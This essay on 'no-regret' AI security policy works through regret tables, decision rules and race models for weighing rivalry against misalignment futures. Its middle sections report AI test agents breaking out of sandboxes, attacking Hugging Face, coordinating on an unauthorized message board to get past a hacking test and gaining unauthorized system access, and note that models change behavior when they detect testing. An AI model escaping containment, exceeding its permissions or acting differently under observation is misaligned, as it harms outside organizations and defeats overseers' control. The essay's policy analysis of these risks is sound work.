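# No-regret security measures and the risk of losing control of AI

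## What no-regret measures are and the two dangers they must face

A no-regret measure is a policy that does at least as well as the alternatives in every future its planners consider. Such measures appeal to AI policymakers because nobody knows how fast the technology will advance or which country will lead it, and a government that waits for certainty may act too late. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) argue that American leaders could see many of the forces behind past surprises such as the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the most difficult forms those forces might take. They therefore want Washington to look for practical steps on AI now, before anyone knows which forecast is right.

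A low-regret measure meets a weaker standard. It may do worse than some alternative in futures where it turns out not to be needed, but only slightly. Writers on AI policy often use the two terms interchangeably, although "no-regret" is a much harder claim to defend.

Both terms depend on a scenario set, the group of contrasting futures against which planners compare policies. Suppose a valley town fears drought in one future and flood in another. A dam helps in both, so the town's planners call it a no-regret measure. If they add an earthquake to the set, the dam becomes the most likely cause of a flood. In its technical sense, "regret" is the gap between how a chosen policy does in a given future and how the best policy for that future would have done. RAND's *Managing AI's Economic Future* includes a similar score in its economic modelling, which measures a policy's opportunity cost against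 the optimal choice.

Two kinds of future matter most for AI security. In a rivalry future, the main danger is that a hostile state, usually China, gains decisive power through AI. Governments that plan for this future try to lengthen their lead (the time by which one developer or country is ahead of the next). They restrict exports of advanced chips and build up compute (the chips, data centers and electricity used to train and run AI). They may also loosen regulation, push AI into the armed forces quickly and keep laboratories secret.

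In a misalignment future, the main danger is misaligned AI, whichever country built it. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals its developers did not intend. The worst outcome is loss of control, when people can no longer correct or shut down the system. A longer lead may help here too, if the leading country uses the extra time to make AI safer. But a country that builds its lead by hurrying may lose control of its own system.

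### Who uses the label

In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) of RAND, an American policy research organization, regard AI as a new force that will sort strong countries from weak ones. They find that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 includes short- and medium-term steps but leaves the country without a comprehensive strategy. After surveying existing strategy documents, they set out six archetypal strategies and end with several steps they call "no-regret", which can serve as first foundations. The label is useful because it lets planners act before they have chosen a strategy. But a step that fits several strategies is safe only against a change of strategy. If all of those strategies took a foreign rival as the main threat, the step could still fail against a different threat.

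Other planners make much the same claim. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, propose "riding out" the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches people at every intellectual task. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, they set aside both winning the race to AGI and slowing it, and give priority to measures that avoid strategic disaster whatever course the technology takes.

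The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, took a more systematic approach. Its researchers described five futures: a plateau in AI progress, a market dominated by a few firms, a US-China arms race, a period of diplomacy, and a "takeoff" in which AI systems fully automate their own development. Evaluators then scored more than forty policies for urgency, political tractability, difficulty and performance across the five futures. CFG's *AI Preparedness* (2026) presents the twenty policies that remained as options that perform well in all five. One is the Special Compute Zone, an area with streamlined permits for data centers and their power supply. CFG rates these zones critical in the takeoff future because a country's own compute becomes a strategic necessity there. But CFG also expects human oversight to become difficult in that future, and its rating does not account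 for whether building faster would make oversight even harder.

Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, and Tal Feldman built a larger scenario set for an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, which Kritik Bakis republished as *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Their scenarios depend on three questions: whether AI progress reaches superintelligence or levels off, whether breakthroughs are easy to copy, and whether China is racing for the frontier. Two answers to each give eight worlds, and Sullivan and Feldman conclude that a few priorities, including compute and energy, hold across most of them. They take loss of control seriously, and in the most dangerous world they consider a mutual restraint agreement with Beijing. But none of the three questions covers whether advanced AI does what its makers intend, so a policy can score well in all eight worlds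 without being tested on this.

### The Institute for Progress and its five criteria

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that works on innovation policy, published the fullest list of measures under the "no-regret" label in August 2026. It was responding to a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable systems, asked the US government to help develop the means to pace automated AI research. Automated AI research is the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up.

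The Institute's analysts found the evidence mixed. A simple forecast by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has AI automating over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Anthropic's benchmarks suggested that its newest models had moved onto a steeper path, while independent benchmarks from the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, the Institute's own summary, admit that they are not certain the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides. They therefore looked for preparatory steps that meet five criteria:

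1. The measure targets only those AI development activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
2. It slows the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
3. It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks never arrive.
4. It does not systematically handicap the more cautious companies and countries.
5. It does not create a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies.

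The 23 recommendations that passed fall into seven areas.

| Area | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 2 | Legal duties on companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated AI research |
| State capacity | 3 | At least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI evaluation body |
| Risk management | 1 | Guidelines for a period of very rapid capability growth |
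| Verification | 6 | Research on technical checks that others are keeping to an agreed limit |
| Resilience | 2 | Stronger cyber and biological defenses |
| Extending the US lead | 7 | Tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, protection of model weights, electricity supply, data center construction |
| International cooperation | 2 | Joint risk guidelines with China |

(Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model; whoever copies them has the model.)

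The largest group of measures extends the American lead. The Institute argues that a longer lead gives the United States more time and leverage to manage the risks of automated AI research. Its analysts also name loss of control among the serious risks, and they warn that competition may draw companies away from monitoring their own models.

None of the five criteria tests whether a measure would make the danger worse if it does appear. The third tests a measure against a future in which the danger never appears, which guards against wasted money. New power lines and data centers pass easily because they restrict nobody and bring benefits either way, but the same electricity can power a reckless training run or a safety experiment. The Institute's version of pacing partly addresses this. Once a risk threshold is crossed, companies would have incentives to move compute and staff from the riskiest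 research to safety work and wider use of existing AI. For now, the Institute asks only for guidelines on how such a shift would work, and it expressly does not ask companies or the government to commit to them. If Congress adopted the whole list tomorrow, construction could start well before there was any arrangement for moving the new compute to safer uses.

### Two crisis exercises at RAND

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises show how much the imagined danger shapes the choice of measures. Over two turns, a facilitator playing the national security adviser leads a group through a fictional crisis, and the participants advise the president.

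*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the first turn, intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company claims to have reached AGI and asks for direct government support. When the players discussed what was holding American companies back, they often favored capital investment and looser energy regulation. Some also wanted to give the labs access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data.

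The players disagreed about what they feared most. Those who feared falling behind China more than they feared AI itself recommended accelerating American work or countering China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some advantage over China to reach an entente with it. The popularity of investment and energy measures is therefore weak evidence that they suit both futures. The game presented these measures as remedies for slow progress, in a scenario that opened with a Chinese deadline. A player who mainly wanted an understanding with Beijing would have had reason to ask how a visible American sprint would affect the chances of reaching one.

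The second exercise presented both dangers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a companion report with the same main title, describes four runs of the Robot Insurgency scenario in 2025, each designed for 10 to 16 players. About fifty people took part in all, roughly a third of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts. As the first turn opens, a massive cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later in the story, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through the world's digital infrastructure and have begun to take over factories, and their motives are unknown.

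In the first turn, the players' advice depended on who they thought had launched the attack. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted an assertive response to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks before the agents spread further. The players recognized that these responses were incompatible, since a government can't mobilize against a country and collaborate deeply with it at the same time. They put great weight on finding out quickly who was responsible.

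They also asked which actions would make sense whoever was to blame, and "no-regret" was their term for these. Three kinds made the list:

- stronger cyberdefenses around critical infrastructure and military assets, including command and communications systems
- the isolation of data centers that might be compromised
- plans to neutralize dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles

All three measures are for defense or containment. None adds to anyone's AI capability, which sets this list apart from the Institute's seven measures for a longer lead. The exercise doesn't rule out building capability, however, because in every run at least some players argued that defense against AI-enabled attacks would itself require AI, and wanted plans to continue developing it through the crisis. Small discussion exercises can't establish which response would have worked, but in this one experienced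 people reversed their advice on China when the culprit changed, and recommended only a short list of actions regardless of the culprit.

### Why misalignment is a live planning case in 2026

The rogue agents in RAND's scenario were fictional. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on July 21, reviewed it under the oversight of its Safety and Security Committee, and brought in outside investigators, including METR. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company and two independent firms published their findings on August 26. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR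 found that about 700 agents took part in the attack over six days. Earlier accounts had put the number at one or two. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board while looking for a way past a hacking test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) grants that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. He heads Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but he urges every frontier company, including his own, to act as if the incident had happened to it. He believes that a swarm with the same misalignment and greater capabilities could have caused catastrophic damage, and he worries that such a swarm could exist within 6 to 12 months.

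Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. The company disclosed a fourth on September 9. According to Infosecurity Magazine, its first search of 141,000 transcripts had missed that case, and a wider search of 481 million found no others. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were connected because of a human error in the configuration. They also ran without the safeguards of the released versions. Anthropic published an assessment of the models' alignment in these cases and signed an agreement that gives METR wide-ranging access for an independent investigation, including to employees, who may share confidential information.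 Amodei counts the company's cases among incidents across the industry that resemble OpenAI's but were less severe. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also covers a separate case from the UK AI Security Institute, whose testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and then saw it take a series of unauthorized actions there. Tests without safeguards are a poor guide to how often released models misbehave, and none of these cases came near a permanent loss of control, but they are enough to justify including a future with misaligned AI in any serious set of scenarios.

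No foreign government caused any of these incidents. Tighter chip controls on China would not have changed OpenAI's test agents, and a new American data center could have run the same agents. Before calling a measure no-regret, its supporters therefore also need to establish whether it helps when the danger comes from a country's own AI.

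## How to test a measure across futures with a regret table

Planners can check whether a measure helps against both dangers by drawing up a regret table, a grid with a row for each option and a column for each future. The procedure has five steps:

1. List the futures. They should differ in ways that could change which option is best, and the choice of option should not affect which future arrives.
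2. List the options, including those that the measure's supporters oppose.
3. Score the loss that each option brings in each future. Higher numbers mean worse results.
4. Compute regret by subtracting the lowest loss in each column from every loss in that column.
5. Find the probability at which the best choice changes.

### A worked example

Suppose a government is choosing among three AI policies. It can accelerate, building AI as fast as possible with few conditions. It can lead with safety conditions, making each increase in capability wait for safety tests. Or it can hold back, stopping the largest training runs until safety research catches up. The losses in this example are made up.

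| Option | Loss in rivalry future | Loss in misalignment future | Regret in rivalry future | Regret in misalignment future | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 10 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Lead with safety conditions | 20 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Hold back | 50 | 20 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

Even the best option in each future carries some loss. Accelerating has a loss of 10 in the rivalry future because racing is expensive, and holding back has a loss of 20 in the misalignment future because another country's AI may still escape control. A no-regret measure would have a zero in both regret columns, and none of the three does. Anyone who looked only at the rivalry column would call acceleration a no-regret policy.

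Before weighing the futures, planners can look for dominance. One option dominates another if it does at least as well in every future and better in at least one. Planners could discard a fourth policy with losses of 25 and 35, because leading with safety conditions does better in both futures. None of the original three dominates another, so the planners need a further rule. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, grants that there is no clearly best way to choose among the options that remain.

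One rule is to minimize expected loss, the average of an option's losses weighted by the probability of each future. If p is the probability of the misalignment future, accelerating has an expected loss of 10 + 50p, leading with safety conditions has 20 + 10p, and holding back has 50 − 30p.

| Probability of misalignment future | 10% | 20% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 15 | 20 | 22.5 | 35 | 47.5 | 55 |
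| Lead with safety conditions | 21 | 22 | 22.5 | 25 | 27.5 | 29 |
| Hold back | 47 | 44 | 42.5 | 35 | 27.5 | 23 |

Accelerating is best below 25%, leading under safety conditions is best between 25% and 75%, and holding back is best above 75%. Accelerating and leading under safety conditions tie at 25%.

Minimax regret doesn't require probabilities. It picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is leading with safety conditions, whose largest regret is 10, compared with 40 for each of the others. An older rule, minimax loss, compares the largest losses instead, which can give far too much weight to one very bad future. Suppose the planners add a future in which a world war breaks out for reasons unrelated to AI, and the three options lose 90, 91 and 89. Minimax loss now picks holding back, because that option loses one or two points less in a war that no AI policy could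 have prevented. The regrets in that future are only 1, 2 and 0, so minimax regret still picks safety conditions.

*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) compares the two rules on random problems with three options, two equally likely scenarios and costs drawn between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.329 under minimax regret and 0.343 under minimax loss. The paper also shows that a planner who is willing to use probabilities will get the same ranking from expected regret as from expected loss. At a probability of 20%, the three policies have expected regrets of 8, 10 and 32, each 12 below the policy's expected loss.

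### From Savage to robust decision making

The statistician Leonard Savage introduced minimax regret in 1951. Abraham Wald, the founder of statistical decision theory, had defended minimax loss as a reasonable rule for people who have no probabilities. According to Manski, Savage found minimax loss "ultrapessimistic" because it could lead someone to ignore any amount of relevant evidence. Minimax regret later spread to flood defense, waste management and climate policy, often under the name "least worst regret". Britain's National Grid has used it in its annual decisions on which network projects to start.

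At RAND, the method grew into robust decision making. Robert Lempert and Steven Popper trace it to the early 1990s, when Lempert was working on climate change and Popper on the transition of Eastern Europe's communist economies, two problems without agreed probabilities. Their colleague Steve Bankes, a computer scientist, was asking how imperfect computer models could help prepare for the next wars instead of the previous ones. The three set out the method in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes 2003). A robust strategy is one with small regret across a wide range of plausible futures, judged by several different sets of values.

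People propose a strategy, and software searches hundreds to millions of scenarios for futures in which it does badly. They then revise the strategy and repeat the search. In the team's trial run, on sustainable development in the twenty-first century, no fixed strategy proved robust, so the team turned to strategies that adjust as new information arrives. The team did not adopt minimax regret unchanged. Savage had described several of its faults, including that a single improbable catastrophe can decide the result and that members of a group can manipulate it by lying about the weights they give to different futures.

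The fifth step comes from the same way of thinking, although a table with three rows and two columns needs no software. Lempert and colleagues recommend asking how far the assumed probabilities would have to move before the conclusion changed. In the example, two officials who put the probability of the misalignment future at 30% and 70% don't need to resolve their disagreement, because both should choose safety conditions. Officials at 20% and 30% do need to resolve theirs, even though their estimates are much closer, because they should make different choices.

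### When the measure changes the odds

The most common error in using such a table is to treat the probability of the misalignment future as fixed. If that probability is 20%, accelerating has an expected loss of 20, compared with 22 for safety conditions. But suppose that accelerating raises the probability to 35%, perhaps because rivals speed up in response and everyone cuts safety work. Its expected loss is then 27.5. If the probability under safety conditions remains 20%, their expected loss stays at 22, and accelerating has the higher expected loss whenever it raises the probability above 24%.

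The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the mistake with a student deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he doesn't study. His table treats passing and failing as if his choice didn't affect them, but studying makes passing more likely. An argument for acceleration can go wrong in the same way by concluding that the safety conditions wasted time if AI turns out to be safe, and that they didn't work if it escapes control.

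The remedy, given in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, is to choose futures that don't depend on which option is chosen. The philosopher Brian Skyrms went further and separated the factors that a choice can influence from those it can't. Governments can influence whether anyone deploys a misaligned system, but they don't decide how hard alignment is, meaning how difficult it is to make an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. The columns should therefore be "alignment is easy" and "alignment is hard", and the chance of the misalignment future should be worked out within each column.

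Suppose alignment has a 50% chance of being hard. If it is easy, the misalignment future never happens. If it is hard, that future has a 70% chance under acceleration and a 40% chance under safety conditions. Averaged over both cases, these figures give the overall chances of 35% and 20%. When alignment is hard, the expected loss is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 10 = 45 under acceleration and 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 20 = 24 under safety conditions.

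| Option | Expected loss if alignment is easy | Expected loss if alignment is hard | Regret if easy | Regret if hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 10 | 45 | 0 | 21 |
| Lead with safety conditions | 20 | 24 | 10 | 0 |

The averages are again 27.5 and 22, but this time the policy can't change the disputed probability. Accelerating is better only if the chance that alignment is hard is below about 32%.

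Minimax regret still has this problem, even though it ignores probabilities. It takes every column as given, so it doesn't penalize a measure for making its own worst column more likely. Anderson and Zachary set this complication aside in their analysis, but they warn planners about the opposite case, in which a decision makes the future that suits it more likely. A country that lays hydrogen pipes, for instance, makes hydrogen heating more likely. Acceleration may instead make the future it handles worst more likely.

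### Which futures make the list

Deleting the misalignment column from the regret table makes acceleration a no-regret policy, even though the evidence about AI hasn't changed. The eight worlds in Sullivan and Feldman's essay, which Kritik Bakis republished, leave out something close to that column because none of their three axes is how hard alignment is.

The essay treats loss of control mostly as a consequence of capability. In a world where AI levels off and China races, it would shift attention from loss of control to misuse, although the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were not superintelligent. Tying loss of control to capability matters most in the essay's first world, where superintelligence is achievable and hard to copy, and China is sprinting toward it. For that world, the essay considers a new Manhattan Project as well as the restraint agreement with Beijing. The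 crash project might be the better choice if alignment is easy, but it could be a disaster if alignment is hard. The framework cannot separate the two cases.

They do suggest that if superintelligence comes within reach, planners might replace the question of whether it is possible with a distinction between "beneficial" and "dangerous" superintelligence. Waiting until then is risky, because governments may already have committed themselves to measures for extending their lead. The proposed axis also partly repeats the student's mistake, since whether a superintelligence is dangerous depends partly on how carefully its makers build it. The difficulty of alignment would be a better axis, and adding it now would only double the number of worlds from eight to sixteen.

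The axis for whether China is racing needs similar care. Sullivan and Feldman expect that Beijing would probably start racing overnight if the United States reached superintelligence while China was not racing. An American sprint that looks best in a world where China is not racing may therefore cause China to start. The essay acknowledges that policy can shape which future emerges, but a planner who scores measures in each world separately can easily forget this.

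The Centre for Future Generations arranges its five futures by the speed of AI progress and by how concentrated the most advanced development is, so alignment difficulty isn't an axis there either. In "The Corked Bottle", one of eight scenarios RAND published in 2025, the world halts AGI development after a large-scale AI malfunction, according to Geopolitic.ro (2025). A measure that only lengthens a lead would be hard to justify in that world because there is no longer a race.

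Adding misalignment to the scenarios may also change how the players behave. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the AGI race as a series of games and extends the model to cumulative risks such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation, which could create conditions for cooperation. Scenarios that omit these risks may therefore make a rival look more determined to race than it would be.

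The number of futures of each kind matters too. Planners who count the worlds in which a measure does well give every world the same probability. With three variants of the rivalry future and one misalignment future, the misalignment future gets a weight of 25%, at which accelerating ties with safety conditions. Adding a fourth rivalry variant with the same losses lowers that weight to 20%, and accelerating does better.

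Minimax regret ignores such duplicates, but it can depend heavily on a few extreme cases. Anderson and Zachary prove that when planners choose a single quantity, such as how many gigawatts of data centers to permit, at most two scenarios determine the answer, provided the loss curves are well behaved. The rule avoids arbitrary probabilities, but the choice of scenarios may be just as arbitrary. Lempert and colleagues therefore prefer to include doubtful futures, since planners can remove an implausible one after scrutiny but can't learn about risks from one they never listed.

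### Invented scores and padded lists of options

Nobody can measure the loss from a misaligned AI that doesn't yet exist, so a score such as 60 looks more precise than it is. This matters because the results change with the scores. If the loss from accelerating in the misalignment future is 40 instead of 60, the probability of misalignment at which accelerating ties with safety conditions rises from 25% to 50%. If the loss is 120, that probability falls to 10%, so a planner who reported "25%" as a finding would mislead the public.

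The scores are more useful for showing what somebody has to believe to prefer one policy. The tie is at 25% because accelerating loses 10 less in the rivalry future and 30 more in the misalignment future, and 10 / (10 + 30) is 25%. People who disagree about acceleration can then argue about the ratio between those two gaps, which is easier to discuss than the policy as a whole. To keep the no-regret label for acceleration, its supporters would have to argue that a country that hurries loses no more in the misalignment future than one that holds back, a strong claim they might never have to make without the table. Some results also hold under large changes in the scores. If the other figures stay the same, minimax regret picks safety conditions whenever the loss from accelerating in the misalignment future is more than 30.

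The other main objection is that the choice depends on which options are listed. Suppose an advocate of acceleration adds a fourth policy, an all-out sprint with no safety testing. The advocate scores it as a gain of 30 in the rivalry future, because it would supposedly end the contest for good, and as a loss of 300 in the misalignment future. The best result in the rivalry column is now a gain of 30, so every other policy's regret there rises by 40. The largest regret is now 40 for accelerating, 50 for safety conditions, 80 for holding back and 280 for the sprint. Accelerating becomes the minimax regret choice, although nobody would choose the sprint and nothing about the first three policies has changed.

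The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954. He thought that an undesirable option should not affect the choice among the others, a principle known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Anderson and Zachary show that any option that is the sole best in at least one future can become the minimax-regret choice if someone adds the right decoy. They point out that companies competing for contracts could exploit this. Compromise options are especially vulnerable because they are often second best everywhere. Savage also came to think less of minimax rules, and put them on a list of "ill-founded" devices in *Foundations of Statistics* (1972).

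The economist Amartya Sen replied that breaking such an axiom is not in itself a fault, because the context of a decision matters. Manski argues that the effect on welfare is what counts, and that when minimax regret yields a single choice, no other option dominates it. A weaker form of independence also still holds. Under the axioms of *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026), adding an option that is never strictly the best in any future can't change the choice among the others. The decoy in the example works only because of its supposed gain in the rivalry future, and it would have failed if the advocate had scored it at zero or a loss there.

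Anderson and Zachary prove that, under a few technical conditions, any regret-based rule that satisfies independence amounts to minimizing expected loss for some set of probabilities. Planners who use regret without naming probabilities therefore have to accept that their choice can depend on which other options are listed. Using both rules is a practical safeguard. Adding the sprint doesn't change the 25% tie between accelerating and safety conditions, so if it changes the minimax-regret choice, planners should be suspicious of the sprint. They can then rerun the table without it and ask for evidence behind its best score.

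## How a security measure can speed a race or buy time for safety

A regret table can show what follows if acceleration raises the chance of the misalignment future, but somebody still has to judge whether a particular measure raises it. Planners can easily skip that judgment, because most security measures target a rival and change the risk from a country's own AI only as a side effect. Five questions cover the main routes:

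1. Does the measure make the rival hurry?
2. Does it lengthen the lead, and does anyone spend the lead on safety?
3. Does it reduce outside scrutiny?
4. Does it put AI into places where failure does more harm?
5. Can the government undo it?

A rival that feels threatened by a security measure may speed up and cut its own safety work. This puts race pressure on the country that adopted the measure, meaning an incentive to cut safety work to avoid falling behind. The size of the effect depends on how fast the rival would have gone anyway. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that China is racing toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, although they can judge only China's public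 conduct. If they are right, China has plenty of room to speed up, and an American measure that convinces Beijing a race has begun could do serious harm. The same measure would do little harm by this route if Beijing is already going as fast as it can.

The claim that chip controls buy time for safety depends on developers using the extra months for safety work, since the months alone don't reduce the risk of misalignment. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead could be "cashed in" for extra alignment work at the critical moment. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes Washington would treat safety as an important goal, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern for it. The lead may also be hard to keep. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) rate AI companies' cybersecurity at level 2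 or 3 on a five-level scale, where level 5 would stop the best-equipped states. A rival that steals the model weights immediately benefits from the leader's work.

Supporters of speed have a good argument that slowing AI would slow safety research too, since researchers need advanced models to study and may soon need them as research assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take this argument seriously. But if development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models. Much safety research also consists of testing whether systems are dangerous, and these tests are of little use to a developer that would lose too much by stopping.

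Outsiders catch failures that a developer misses or plays down. In the Hugging Face case, outside investigators found that far more agents had taken part than earlier accounts suggested. Developers in a race have reason to keep their work secret, because competitors copy good ideas, and they also spend less time on testing. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the policy researcher Miles Brundage observes that outside testing of new models typically lasts a few days to a few weeks, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. He attributes the change partly to more mature safety procedures and partly to competition.

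Where a government uses AI affects how much damage a failure does, even if the chance of failure stays the same. A misaligned model that drafts letters can do less harm than the same model in a weapons system. Rendall and colleagues worry that a race would automate warfare faster, leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis and tempt weaker nuclear powers to let AI make launch decisions. In a regret table, a measure that speeds up these military uses raises the loss in the misalignment column.

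The last question matters because evidence of misalignment may come late. Frontier models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes adjust their behavior, so a system may look safe until after people have come to rely on it. A government can repeal a rule, but it can't take back model weights that a rival has copied or cancel a crash program that it provoked abroad. Frelinger and Mueller include this concern in their "rideout" strategy, which aims to keep as many long-term options open for decision-makers as possible.

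### A race model step by step

Economists and political scientists have studied the questions about haste and leads with formal models. The best known comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, and works as follows:

1. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI.
2. Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and some maximum. A high maximum means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
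3. Each team picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
4. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. Precautions therefore slow a team down.
5. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
6. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins. At 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

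Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone.

Suppose there are two teams, the maximum capability is 2 and enmity is 1. The leader has a capability of 1.6 and the laggard 1.3, and both know this. If the laggard drops all precautions, it scores 1.3. To stay ahead, the leader can therefore have a safety level of at most 0.3, and at that level the chance of disaster is 70%.

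In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6, which cuts the chance of disaster to 40%. To catch up, the laggard would have to lower its own safety level to 0.3. That would give it a 30% chance of a success worth 1, which is no better than letting the leader have a 60% chance of a success that the laggard values at 0.5.

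If each team knows only its own capability and enmity is again 1, then in equilibrium each team sets its safety level at half its capability, so the leader picks 0.8 and the laggard 0.65. The leader still wins, and the chance of disaster is only 20%, compared with 70% when the leader knew its rival was close. Had the laggard's capability been 0.4, knowing it would have reduced the risk, because the leader could have chosen total safety and still won.

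The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* and averaged over every capability the teams might have.

| Teams | Maximum capability | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

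In the first row, the danger is greater when teams know more. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. When the teams also know each other's capability, the leader takes large risks whenever the runner-up is close behind, however strong both teams are, and that happens more often. The last row is an exception. When skill counts for little, most teams that know only their own capability are weak enough to take large risks, and with low enmity it is safer for them to know each other's capability too.

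The rule for the leader's safety level also shows how a measure can lengthen a lead and still raise the chance of disaster. Suppose a government increases its lead from 0.3 to 0.4 in a way that raises enmity from 0.5 to 0.8. The leader's safety level falls from 0.6 to 0.5, and the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 50%. Even this result is optimistic about the measure, because the leader in the model can use its lead only for safety, whereas a real company could use the time to build a stronger model.

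### Adding luck to the race

In that model, the team with the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), two states compete, and the one with the lower score can still win. A quantity called decisiveness sets how reliably the higher score wins. With a score advantage of 0.3, a state wins about 57% of the time if decisiveness is 1 and about 95% of the time if it is 10.

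Luck generally makes the race safer, because cutting corners helps less when the outcome is uncertain. It also changes the effect of knowledge. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness is above about 6, and safer below that level, where luck matters more. Two states that know they are close both raise their safety levels quickly as luck becomes more important, and a state that knows it is far behind has little reason to gamble.

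Their example of the dangerous kind of knowledge is the space race. President Eisenhower gave speed a low priority in the American satellite program until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. He learned from the launch that the Soviets were further along than he had thought, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later.

Emery-Xu and colleagues make a second change to the basic model that fits AI especially well. In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. In their version, the loser's safety level also affects the risk, because countries run risky tests during the race. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were still in testing, long before anyone had won. With this change, both sides take less care, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions.

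Planners therefore need to estimate how decisive the AI race is, but nobody can measure this directly. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that governments will tend to believe a race is decisive when they expect fast and predictable progress. In 2023 they warned that hype about language models could add needless risk, since experts then thought transformative AI was decades away. Rendall and colleagues report that many experts now expect AGI within ten years, which makes governments more likely to act as if a small lead will decide the race.

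Two models suggest other ways the size of the gap matters. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, when rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds off using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. *The IAEA Solution* describes a bargain in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology in exchange for the leader sharing other discoveries. When the prize for leading is large, the bargain works only for some sizes of gap, so a security measure that changes the gap may also rule out a deal.

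### When holding back becomes the better choice

Governments also decide whether to race at all. Root starts with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would do better if they cooperated. In this game, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating on AI, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds the prospect of AGI "wonder weapons", repeated rounds of play and the option of a preemptive strike, and each addition makes the competition worse. The effect of repeated play is surprising, because it often helps cooperation by letting players punish a cheat in the next round. Cooperation, in the form of support for nonproliferation, becomes possible only when Root adds cumulative risks such as misalignment.

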